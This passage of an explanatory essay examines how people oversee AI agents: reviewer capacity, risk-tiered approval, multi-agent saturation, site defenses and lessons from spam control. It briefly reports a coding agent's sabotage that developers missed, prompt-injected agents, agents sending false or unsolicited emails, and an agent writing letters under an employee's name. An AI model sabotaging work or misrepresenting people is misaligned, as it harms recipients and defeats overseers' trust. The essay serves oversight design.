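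Turan also tested how far reviewers agree about what is risky, using a language model to play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. A guard's results therefore depend on whose tolerance for risk it copies, but the test doesn't measure how much real people would disagree.

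Someone who wants a bad action approved may also deliberately overload the reviewers, which is another reason to keep routine requests out of their queue.

### Sorting actions by risk

The usual way to save reviewers' attention is to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions by itself. It also takes medium-risk actions but notifies the operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's explicit approval. AWS also advises deployers to monitor how many requests are waiting and to pass requests to a second reviewer when the first is unavailable.

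Other companies use similar arrangements. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued to the US government that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Singapore's framework for agents calls for human approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked off limits.

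The rule for sorting actions should depend on what an action does as well as its subject. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points out that a privacy harm can be a draft the user can still delete or a disclosure nobody can take back. A rule that escalates everything involving private data would fill the review queue with drafts.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a prototype of such a system before Anthropic released auto mode. A small model checked each pending action, approved about 90% as routine, and sent anything sensitive to a human through Slack (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Zhou shelved the prototype when auto mode came out. The account appears on Anthropic's own website and doesn't give the number of dangerous actions the small model approved, so it shows that people found the arrangement workable but not that it was safe.

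Sending 10% of actions to a person makes the opening example manageable. The four agents would produce 40 requests an hour, which take 20 minutes to review, and the average wait would be about 15 seconds. But with 12 agents, the reviewer would again have no time to spare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises deployers to convert any escalation percentage into the number of cases people must review.

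A team of reviewers can keep up with one system but fall behind with another of nearly equal accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If those shares applied to 400 actions an hour, the first system would require 157 reviews an hour and the second 118. A single reviewer who can do 120 an hour would fall behind with the first and barely keep up with the second.

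Even well-sorted requests need a reviewer who takes them seriously. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by their coding agent. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the alerts.

### Approving plans, sampling and setting limits

Reviewers could also check plans instead of individual steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents its intended approach and the user can edit, approve or reject it before anything happens. If each task has one plan and takes about 12 actions, the four agents' 400 actions an hour would come to about 33 plans, which one person could review by spending no more than 108 seconds on each. Users also seem to engage more with plans, which they reject far more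 often than permission prompts.

Plan approval suits decisions about whether to do something at all. If an agent at AI Village had needed approval for a plan to email thanks to famous programmers, Sage's staff could have stopped all the emails with one refusal. Plan approval works less well for problems that arise during the work. Anthropic acknowledges that agents often run into things the plan didn't cover, and it trains Claude to pause when Claude is unsure. On complex tasks, Claude checks in about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more. The agent therefore decides when many of the questions reach a person, and it won't ask about a mistake it hasn't recognized.

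Sampling finished work takes even less attention. Reading 5% of the 400 actions takes ten minutes an hour. If one action in 100 has a fault that the reviewer would recognize, the chance of finding at least one is about 19% in the first hour and about 81% over an eight-hour day. Sampling is therefore good at finding recurring faults, though only after some have done damage. Anyone who had checked the facts in the first 15 of AI Village's error-ridden emails to NGOs and journalists would almost certainly have seen the problem.

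Reviewers of finished work still have to know what to look for. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not a task's defect was easy to catch.

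Deployers can also reduce the number of decisions by limiting what the agent may do. Some programmers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* keep a list of things the agent must never delete. A sandbox also reduces requests, although Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability. Limits on run length are already common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

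*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting total review time, for example to 100 hours a week across the whole institution, so that nobody has to rush. This cap protects the quality of each review but doesn't reduce demand. If requests keep growing while the cap stays fixed, the institution must either turn away a growing share of them or let the backlog grow indefinitely.

### When agents start other agents

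These sums become harder when an agent can hand work to other agents. If each of the four agents starts three helpers that work at the same pace, the deployer has 16 agents and 1,600 actions an hour, even though nobody decided to quadruple the reviewer's workload. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this oversight saturation. They warn that it can set in long before any visible failure, because a team that approves everything looks as if it has found nothing to refuse.

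More reading time would solve only part of the problem. One agent may base a decision on another's summary of a third agent's work, so no single log contains the whole reasoning. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand over work in a standard form that states the objective, sender, recipient and task. They also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of finished jobs, including the points where someone could have stepped in. If reviewers can't reconstruct a job afterwards with the full record, they probably couldn't follow it while it was happening.

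*Overseeing AI Agents at the Origin and at the Point of Impact* proposes a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk. When requests exceed this limit, the system should slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Deployers should measure how long reviewers look at each request and how many planted errors they catch, then compare this with what the same people catch when they have enough time. The platform can also cap the number of helpers and how often they may use outside services. The recommendations draw on existing research and consultation with industry, and the paper doesn't test how well they work together.

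### What sorting misses

Like any step-by-step review, sorting can miss harm that builds up from steps that each look harmless. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. This can happen without an attacker. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, while rescheduling a meeting, doesn't confirm the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person.

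Wang and colleagues tested how well models find such failures in 596 records of agents at work, which averaged 24 steps. Most records were synthetic, with errors the team had inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. When it had to find the risky steps and identify the exact type of error, its score dropped to 36, even though the test accepted answers up to three steps away. A guard like this could alert a reviewer that something in a long run had gone wrong, but would often point to the wrong place. The model also had the completed record, while a guard that approves actions one at a time has to decide before the later steps exist.

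Sorting actions by severity is also harder when the harm falls on someone other than the deployer. An email can't be unsent, but most deployers would say it does very little damage, so a rule that weighs both reversibility and severity could easily let it through. The recipient may disagree, as Rob Pike did, and a better model on the deployer's side can't resolve that disagreement.

Some users review everything that goes to another person, so they don't have to estimate severity. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code, he reads each comment before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Vorwerck presents these as personal preferences. They may have more to do with courtesy or reputation than with protecting the recipient,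 but the recipient still benefits.

This rule is often practical because messages are usually a small share of an agent's actions. AI Village's agents sent roughly 300 emails over two weeks, and a person spending 30 seconds on each could have read them all in two and a half hours. Checking the claims in them would have taken longer, but far less work than approving every click. The rule takes much more work when contacting people is the agent's main job. At the same reading rate, a company whose agents send 10,000 messages a day would need about 83 hours of reading a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers.

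## What can the people and systems on the receiving end do?

A company that doesn't want to pay ten reviewers can let its agents send the 10,000 messages without anyone reading them first. The recipients then depend on their own defenses or those of the services they use.

Websites have some of the most developed defenses, because their owners have dealt with automated visitors since the 1990s. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic to sites on the company's network is now automated, and that agents are the fastest-growing part. The automated share also includes search engines and many other programs that aren't agents, and Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that the company's November position paper gives no figure for agents alone. Cloudflare filters traffic for more than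 a fifth of web domains and sells bot-management tools, so it gains if site owners worry about agents.

### Names and signatures

A program that requests a web page normally sends its name in a line of text called the user agent. When ChatGPT fetches a page for someone, the name is "ChatGPT-User". A site can block requests that carry that name. But the program supplies the text itself, so an operator who expects to be blocked can leave the name out or use an ordinary browser's name, and a scraper can claim to be Google's crawler. The agent's name can also be missing without any deceit, because an agent that controls a real copy of Chrome normally sends Chrome's name.

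Web Bot Auth, a group of draft internet standards, lets sites check which operator sent a request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the protocol. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a standard web address. The agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from parts of the request and attaches it before sending the request. The site's server fetches the public key and checks whether the signature matches. Only someone with the private key could have made a matching signature, so the site can identify the operator without relying on the user agent text, as the explainer *Web Bot Auth* points out.

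A missing signature is much less informative. The visitor may be a person, an agent whose operator hasn't adopted the standard, or an agent whose operator wants to stay hidden. Ordinary browsers don't sign requests, so a site that refused every unsigned request would shut out its human visitors. Signatures are therefore more useful for admitting honest operators' agents than for blocking dishonest ones.

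A valid signature doesn't show what the agent is about to do either. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is knocking but not whether to open the door. The operator that signs may be a company with many customers, and its signature looks the same whether a customer is buying shoes or testing stolen passwords. An agent hijacked through prompt injection also signs correctly. Rob Pike would have gained little from a signature, because the email he received already gave the project's name and web address.

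Other proposals would give the recipient more information. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, would have operators publish each agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A site could then notice when an agent's behavior doesn't match its description, although the operator writes that description. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025) argues that third parties must also be able to verify who gave an agent its authority and the exact limits of that authority. Such verification might have helped the alcohol licensing officials in Stockholm, who got letters from the agent Mona under an employee's name. It would not have helped Pike, because Sage really had told its agents to do random acts of kindness.

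### Published rules and blocks

Many site owners use a file called robots.txt to list the bots they don't want and the pages those bots should avoid. The file works only if the bot's operator respects it. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how AI bots disregarded the stated rule of Local News Matters, a Californian site, until the site found a way to block them.

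Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler in their robots.txt files, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. An AI tool that obeys these files may therefore have easier access to misinformation than to reputable reporting. This would harm the public, but no single news site has much reason to take that harm into account.

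To enforce a rule, the site's server, or a service such as Cloudflare that stands in front of it, has to refuse requests that break the rule. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now refuse AI bots by default and admit only crawlers they have approved. A site that keeps a list of approved bots doesn't have to keep up with every new bot, as it would with a list of banned ones. But a new operator with good intentions has to ask each site for permission, and a bot that passes for a person still gets in.

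In July 2026 Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on its free plan, separate controls for three kinds of AI traffic. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, describe the controls and the defaults planned for new sites from September 15, 2026:

| Type of traffic | What the bot does | Default on pages with ads |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Indexes pages so that it can answer questions about them later | Allow |
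| Agent | Visits a page to get something done for a person, usually in real time | Block |
| Training | Collects pages to train a model | Block |

Site owners can change these settings. Lee and Becker treat an advertisement as a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page, so the default protects advertising income and has little to do with whether an agent causes harm. It could stop an agent from reading a recipe aloud to someone who can't see the screen if the page has ads, but wouldn't stop an approved agent from filling in a contact form on a page without them.

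The controls can also reduce the number of visitors to a site. Google, Apple and Microsoft run crawlers that collect pages for both search and training. Under the September rules, a customer who blocks training also blocks these crawlers, unless they opt out. A small site that depends on search engines for its readers would lose many of them.

Cloudflare also keeps a list of verified bots. To join it, an operator must identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, though verification no longer guarantees entry. This gives recipients some collective power, because an operator that loses its verified status could lose access to a large part of the web, while a ban from one small site would have almost no effect on it.

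### Limits on volume

A rate limit caps the number of requests a server accepts from one source in a given time. The server can enforce it without identifying the visitor or its purpose. A rate limit would work well against the misconfigured price-monitoring agent that Chocron and colleagues describe, which floods another company's servers.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one source. Suppose 1,000 people use the same agent service to visit a shop's website. 999 of them make 10 requests an hour each and one makes 5,000, for a total of nearly 15,000. If the shop accepts only 5,000 requests an hour from the whole service, it refuses two-thirds of them, and most of the refusals affect people who did nothing wrong. A limit of 50 requests an hour per person would affect only the heavy user, but the shop can't apply it unless it can tell the users apart.

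Cloudflare acknowledges that its own tools have this problem. Sites usually respond to an attack by blocking all further traffic from the same source, but on an agent platform this could also shut out honest users, such as someone ordering a pizza. Cloudflare now offers site owners a Hashed User ID, which Rijo reports lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. This works only if the agent's operator assigns the IDs properly and prevents abusive users from opening new accounts.

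A lasting code for each user could also let sites track a person's activity across visits. To prevent this, Cloudflare proposes anonymous credentials, a cryptographic method that lets users show they are within a limit without revealing who they are. Lee and Becker admit that their own system of trust may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable".

Rate limits don't help when an agent spreads its actions over many recipients. AI Village's agents emailed so many different charities and journalists that a limit set by any one of them would probably never have been reached, and Pike received only one email.

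### Confirming important transactions

A recipient can also hold a transaction until the customer confirms it, for example in a bank's phone app. This is a form of in-loop approval, but the recipient decides when to require it, so a deployer who finds it annoying can't switch it off. This check fails if the agent also controls the phone or inbox that receives the confirmation request.

Banks have reason to want such a check. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026) reports that Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, said in October that some agents use shared login details and read information off the screen to transfer money. He called these methods unsafe and said the bank tries to block them. If an agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank can't tell from the password whether the customer or the agent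 chose to make a payment, but a separate confirmation gives it some evidence.

Customers have to answer the bank's requests for approval, which is a small burden if the bank asks only about large or unusual transfers. If the bank asks about every payment, customers may approve by reflex, as Anthropic suspects many Claude Code users do.

Confirmation also mainly protects the person who gives it. A deployer who is happy for an agent to bother strangers will also confirm a request to do so. Confirmation helps outsiders more when an agent misrepresents somebody. The officials in Stockholm could have phoned the employee whose name was on Mona's letter and learned that the employee hadn't written it, although this would have taken more of their time.

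### Rules for submitted work

Organizations that receive code, bug reports or papers can't rely on blocking agents, because a person can submit an agent's work from an ordinary account. Many have changed their conditions for accepting work.

At the end of January 2026, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities, to remove the incentive to send in careless reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had written that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI output and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. Roughly three-quarters were wrong for other reasons, so AI was responsible for only part of the problem. Each report occupied three or four people, typically for at least half an hour, which meant the team spent 30 to 40 hours of work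 for every real vulnerability it found. Ending the rewards also meant that curl no longer paid researchers who did good work.

Better agents don't necessarily reduce the workload, and filtering out bad reports doesn't reduce the time spent on good ones. In spring 2026 Stenberg said that good reports had largely replaced the worthless ones, but so many arrived that he spent hours a day on them. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said reports had increased from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

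Other projects restrict how contributors may use AI. In June 2025, QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, adopted a policy of declining any code that its maintainers believe came from an AI model, mainly because of doubts about copyright. Maintainers have to guess which code the policy covers. LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages, allows AI but requires contributors to read and review its output before they ask anyone else to. Its maintainers judge whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. LLVM's rule, like webpack's, gives maintainers grounds to close a bad submission quickly, but they still have to open it first.

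STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further in making authors show that they understand their work. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under experimental rules for the 2027 conference, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

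The video requirement is perhaps the most interesting of these rules, because an honest author who knows the paper can make a video fairly quickly, while somebody who generated the paper overnight has to learn the material or risk public embarrassment. Disclosure rules like webpack's depend on the contributor's honesty. A video gives some direct evidence that the author understands the paper, though a fluent speaker could still read out an explanation that a model wrote.

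The rules haven't kept the number of submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for previous editions. There might have been more without the rules, but a limit per author has little effect when many more people submit. Few researchers would send five papers to one conference anyway. Publishing names also does little to deter people who have no reputation in the field to lose.

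### Letting a model read first

Recipients can have a model sort what arrives and pass on only what deserves a person's attention. At curl in 2025, 5 security reports in 100 were genuine. If a model discarded 90% of the bad reports and wrongly discarded 10% of the good ones, the maintainers of such a project would read about 14 reports instead of 100, and would miss one genuine vulnerability for every 200 reports received. These error rates are hypothetical, and a real project would have to estimate its own by having someone read a sample of the discarded reports.

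An outsider who reports a serious flaw and gets an automatic rejection may not try again. Sorting the queue of reports saves less work than deleting from it, but it is safer because a person can still read a report at the bottom.

Triage models are also exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic can keep outside text away from auto mode's classifier, but a triage model has to read the stranger's message to judge it, so the sender can try to manipulate the model directly.

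A triage model also cannot confirm facts that neither it nor the recipient has access to. It would have been no better than a human reader at catching the AI Village agents' false claim about Heifer International. Triage should work better where the recipient can run a test, such as checking whether the example in a bug report crashes the program.

### When a block stops the wrong visitor

Sites turn away some agents that are working for customers the sites want. Meta's personal agent, Muse, ran into checks on Walmart's website even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners. Walmart said it hadn't designed the checks to stop Muse, according to InternetUA. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) also attributes many blocks to general protection against bots. It reports that Meta and other companies are working on a common standard for authorized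 agents.

The same systems can also block people. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, expects people to see more tests that ask them to prove they aren't robots. A reader who commented on Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* described grandparents who had ordinary browser settings but failed such a test, didn't know what to do, and could no longer use a news site. One anecdote doesn't show how common this is, and a site may not find out, because people who can't get in have little opportunity to complain.

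The Techdirt article is about people who choose a tool to read for them. Its author gives an AI editing tool the sources for a draft so that it can check the facts, but the tool won't read articles from *The New York Times* or NBC News. The author distinguishes between copying a whole site to train a model and looking at one page because a user asked. The article warns that if sites may block any tool that comes between a user and a page, they could also block the software that many visually impaired people rely on to read web pages to them.

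The article gives no example of a site that has blocked a screen reader in this way. Ordinary screen readers run on the user's own computer and work with the page after the browser has loaded it, so a rule against remote agents needn't affect them. The risk is greater for someone who has an agent do the whole task because they can't use a mouse or follow a complicated form. The server receives requests from an agent, with no indication that the person has few other ways to use the site.

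It is hard to tell from what suppliers publish how often sites make these mistakes. Lee and Becker's announcement gives no error rates for Cloudflare's controls. Even a low rate could matter on a busy site. If a shop has 100,000 human visitors a day and a check wrongly stops 1% of them, it turns away 1,000 people a day. A useful measurement would also have to include the agents a site misses, which requires sending in known agents and counting how many get through.

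### Blocking for business reasons

In October 2026 The Verge reported that companies were turning AI agents away, and Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes the report at length. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program. JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab confirmed that they keep agents out of customer accounts, citing security. Users said their agents could no longer use Cars.com and Amtrak. Delta Air Lines' position is less clear. The Verge reported that it was preventing agents from booking tickets for users, but InternetUA reports that the airline said it had no system for bookings by outside agents and didn't confirm that it was blocking any on purpose.

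Security may not be banks' only motive for blocking agents. Huxiu's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Citi and Bank of America worry about agents moving customers' money to accounts that pay more. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 1.5% interest on all of it would cost them about $24 billion a year. The article makes a similar point about airlines and shops, since an agent may skip the seat upgrades that airlines sell during booking and the advertising that shops sell.

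The banks' security concerns may still be sincere, since an agent with a customer's password could do a lot of damage. A bank can have both security and commercial reasons for blocking agents. But a block that protects a customer from theft may also keep that customer from getting a better interest rate, and an outsider can't easily tell which purpose it mainly serves. According to Neely, Meta says that sites that refuse Muse are turning away the customer behind the agent.

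The sites reply that they may set their own terms. Amazon, which is in a lawsuit with the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent, said that outside agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) quotes this statement and also describes Amazon's own agent, Buy For Me, which buys products for shoppers from other companies' websites. Amazon therefore benefits from access to other sites while restricting access to its own.

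The reply is stronger for sites that gain nothing from automated visits. Several readers told Techdirt that traffic costs money and that small sites were struggling to stay online. The digital rights group EFF defends automated access because it supports journalism, research and comparison shopping. But in an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, EFF concedes that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline, and that some owners can't afford to upgrade.

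A volunteer who pays for a server can reasonably refuse visitors that cost too much. A bank that holds a customer's savings has a weaker claim to decide which tools the customer may use, especially if it offers no safe way for an agent to connect. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have taken a middle course by letting Muse shop on their sites under agreements with Meta. Such agreements suit large companies better than a new agent developer, who may not have the staff to negotiate with every shop.

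### Recipients without a filter

Most of these defenses require the recipient to have a website and somebody to look after it. Cloudflare's free plan gives a small site the three basic controls, but BotBase, its searchable directory of known bots, is for large customers on the Enterprise plan. A small charity might not know that the basic controls exist. Those controls wouldn't have protected anyone from the AI Village emails, because the agents sent them through Gmail and didn't need access to the recipients' websites.

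An individual has even fewer options. Pike could hardly publish intake rules for his inbox or require strangers to send a video. Apart from relying on his mail provider's filters, he could only block the sender afterwards, which would not have protected the agent's next recipient.

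## What does the history of spam control show?

Blocking a sender protects one inbox, but reporting the message as spam can protect other people's too, because mail providers pool users' reports and use them against the sender's later messages. Providers have fought unwanted automated email for decades, both where it is sent and where it arrives, so their experience is a useful guide to how the two kinds of defense work together.

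### Defenses at each end

An email provider can limit how many messages an account sends, or close the account. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) reports that Yahoo received about 2.5 million sign-ups a day in 2011. Yahoo closed a quarter of the new accounts immediately because of suspicious patterns, such as a series of numbered names, and another quarter within a week because of the mail they sent. Many services also required people to pass a CAPTCHA, a test of reading distorted letters, before they could sign up. Spammers responded by hiring people to solve the tests, and the advertised pay fell from nearly $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

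Three standards help the receiving service check where a message came from, though not whether the recipient wants it. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, much as Web Bot Auth does for web requests. DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line, which the reader sees, matches the one that SPF or DKIM verified. It also lets the domain's owner publish a policy for messages that fail.

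At the destination, the provider can refuse mail from blacklisted servers. A filter then checks the rest for signs of spam, including words and links from messages that other users have reported. Spammers try to evade the filter by misspelling words and changing links. Providers also give each sending domain and server a reputation based on its earlier mail.

Complaints let recipients influence senders. When Gmail users click "report spam", Google calculates the share of a sender's messages that users reported that day and shows it to the sender on a dashboard. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that as this share rises, delivery gets worse for every type of message the sender sends. A shop whose advertisements annoy people may therefore find its receipts and password resets in the spam folder too. Recipients only have to click a button to give the shop a commercial reason to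 change what it sends.

Spammers have tried to manipulate this system. In four months of 2009, 63% of the "not spam" votes at Yahoo came from users who had never voted "spam", which suggests that spammers were vouching for their own messages. The penalties can also fall on the wrong sender. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* warns that when several senders share a domain or server address, all of them can get a poor reputation.

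### A hundred dollars of cost for each dollar earned

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so the cost to others was roughly a hundred times their revenue.

Most of the cost was the time people spent on spam. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a critical British blog, reconstructed the sum:

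- Spammers sent 90 billion messages a day, and 1.2% of them reached inboxes, which is 1.08 billion a day or about 394 billion a year.
- At five seconds each, people spent 547.5 million hours a year deleting them.
- At $25 an hour, that time was worth about $13.7 billion.

Rao and Reiley added about $6.5 billion for servers, anti-spam software and the staff to run it.

The five-second figure is partly a guess. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans reports that the people he asked took closer to one second, which would cut the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion. He also puts spammers' revenue higher, at around $300 million. Using both of his figures lowers the ratio to about 31 to 1, which is still very high.

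It is also unclear whose costs these are. The paper's abstract attributes them to Americans, but Stop Junk Mail points out that the sum counts all 90 billion messages, which were sent worldwide. Many recipients earned less than $25 an hour, so the sum probably overstates the value of their time. The blog also objects to pricing the time at all, since hardly anyone would have spent those few seconds earning money. That is a fair point about lost output, though people can still reasonably resent losing the time.

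The revenue estimate has firmer support, because researchers had infiltrated botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that send most spam. One team altered 345 million advertisements for medicines to count the responses. Blacklists stopped about three-quarters of the advertisements. The other 82 million produced 28 attempted purchases, about one in three million.

Spam could be profitable at tiny response rates because sending it cost almost nothing. Stop Junk Mail compares a break-even rate of 0.0001% for spam with roughly 2% for paper junk mail. Recipients couldn't stop spam by ignoring it, because nearly all of them already did. Rao and Reiley estimated that without filters and other defenses people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year. They cautioned against taking this number literally, because people would probably give up on email first.

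### Cutting off McColo

The most famous action against spam at its origin was the disconnection of McColo, a Californian hosting company, on November 11, 2008. McColo rented servers to the people who controlled several major botnets. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) recounts that complaints to the company achieved nothing. *The Washington Post* then showed the results of an investigation to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both disconnected it. Six botnets lost contact with their controllers and stopped sending spam.

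Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year from its Postini mail security service, reported that spam fell 70% after the McColo shutdown. But the hijacked computers were still infected and the spammers were still free. According to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), spam was back at its old volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) used data from a different security company and also found that the volume had recovered.

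Later actions had mixed results:

| Target | Date | Effect on spam |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, a host | November 2008 | Fell 70%, recovered in about four months |
| 3FN, a host | 2009 | Recovered in less than a month |
| Real Host, a host | 2009 | Recovered in two days |
| Mega-D, Waledac and other botnets | Late 2009 to early 2010 | Little change |
| Rustock, a botnet | March 2011 | Fell by about a third |

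Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), which covers the hosts and botnets of 2009 and 2010, suggests that spammers who lost one botnet bought or rented another. The Rustock botnet was unusually large, with more than a million infected computers. Microsoft and its partners had to work out how Rustock's software worked and get court orders in two countries before they could seize its control servers.

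Even a four-month reduction spared people a lot of spam. Filters were still necessary, but the reduction changed which ones worked. Clayton studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the disconnection, the provider could reject as many as 900,000 messages on some days just because they were addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterwards this check caught only about 50,000 a day. Blacklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam, so a provider that relied on them alone would have seen less improvement than one that examined content.

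Spamhaus, which compiles blacklists, complained that it and others had warned about McColo for several years. The network companies could have cut off McColo's service at any time, but they apparently saw no pressing reason to until a newspaper contacted them. A company at the origin may be well placed to stop harm and still do nothing, because the harm falls on strangers and the customer pays its bills.

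### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo later used their control of the destination to impose duties on senders at the origin. Google announced its rules in October 2023, with Yahoo's support (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*), and they took effect in February 2024. Google applies them to bulk senders, defined as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender who reaches that number once is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

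Google requires bulk senders to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and act on those requests within two days. Senders should also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 5 and 15 complaints a day for a sender of 5,000 daily messages. A sender whose rate exceeds 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Since November 2025 Google has enforced the rules more strictly, and it may reject messages that don't comply.

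EmailCloud's *2024* gives the same 0.3% limit for Yahoo. Yahoo is less specific about who counts as a bulk sender. According to Mailgun, which provides email services to businesses, a Yahoo manager advised every organization that regularly sends mass messages to consider itself a bulk sender.

Google reported that users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the rules, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practices. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these figures from a *Forbes* report. Valimail sells authentication services, and Google was describing the success of its own policy.

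The figures show that many senders did what Google required. They don't measure how much less spam people received, because the count of unauthenticated messages also falls when an honest company starts signing the newsletter it always sent. Authentication still helps indirectly, since impostors find it harder to hide among properly signed mail, and reputations can be tied to domains more reliably.

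The rules could work because legitimate businesses need to reach Gmail users. A company that has used the same domain for years can't abandon it as easily as a spammer abandons a botnet. Google could also enforce the rules just by refusing to deliver mail, without taking anyone to court or persuading a hosting company to act.

### Why agents' messages are harder to filter

Spam filters rely heavily on detecting high volume, repetition and disguised senders, but an agent's email may have none of these. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* notes that the AI Village emails came through authenticated, legitimate infrastructure. It also argues that they were clearly spam by Spamhaus's definition, which covers unsolicited mail with substantially similar content sent at scale. That classification is debatable because an agent can write a different message to each person. The recipients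 may all be equally annoyed, but a filter for repeated text would have little to detect.

The bulk-sender rules would also miss many agents. AI Village's agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, far below the threshold of 5,000 a day. If a million people each had an agent that sent three unwanted emails a day, the agents would send three million in total, but no sender would come close to the threshold. A complaint rate also means little for someone who sends three messages, since a single complaint makes the rate 33%. A mail provider could instead track complaints about each agent product, but only if the messages carried reliable evidence of which product wrote them.

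Rao and Reiley's ratio doesn't apply directly to agents either. A well-written personal message takes longer to dismiss than an advertisement for pills. At $25 an hour, five seconds of attention is worth about 3.5 cents and thirty seconds about 21 cents. But some messages from agents are useful to their recipients, whereas almost no spam was.

Deployers are often easier to hold to account than spammers, which favors action at the origin. Many are companies with a name, a bank account and customers they want to keep. Criminals moved to new hosts after McColo was shut down, but Sage answered its critics publicly and changed its agents' instructions within days. A rule requiring deployers to review messages to strangers, or to honor requests to stop, would be effective against a business like Sage.

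### The agents that wrote to Bruce Schneier
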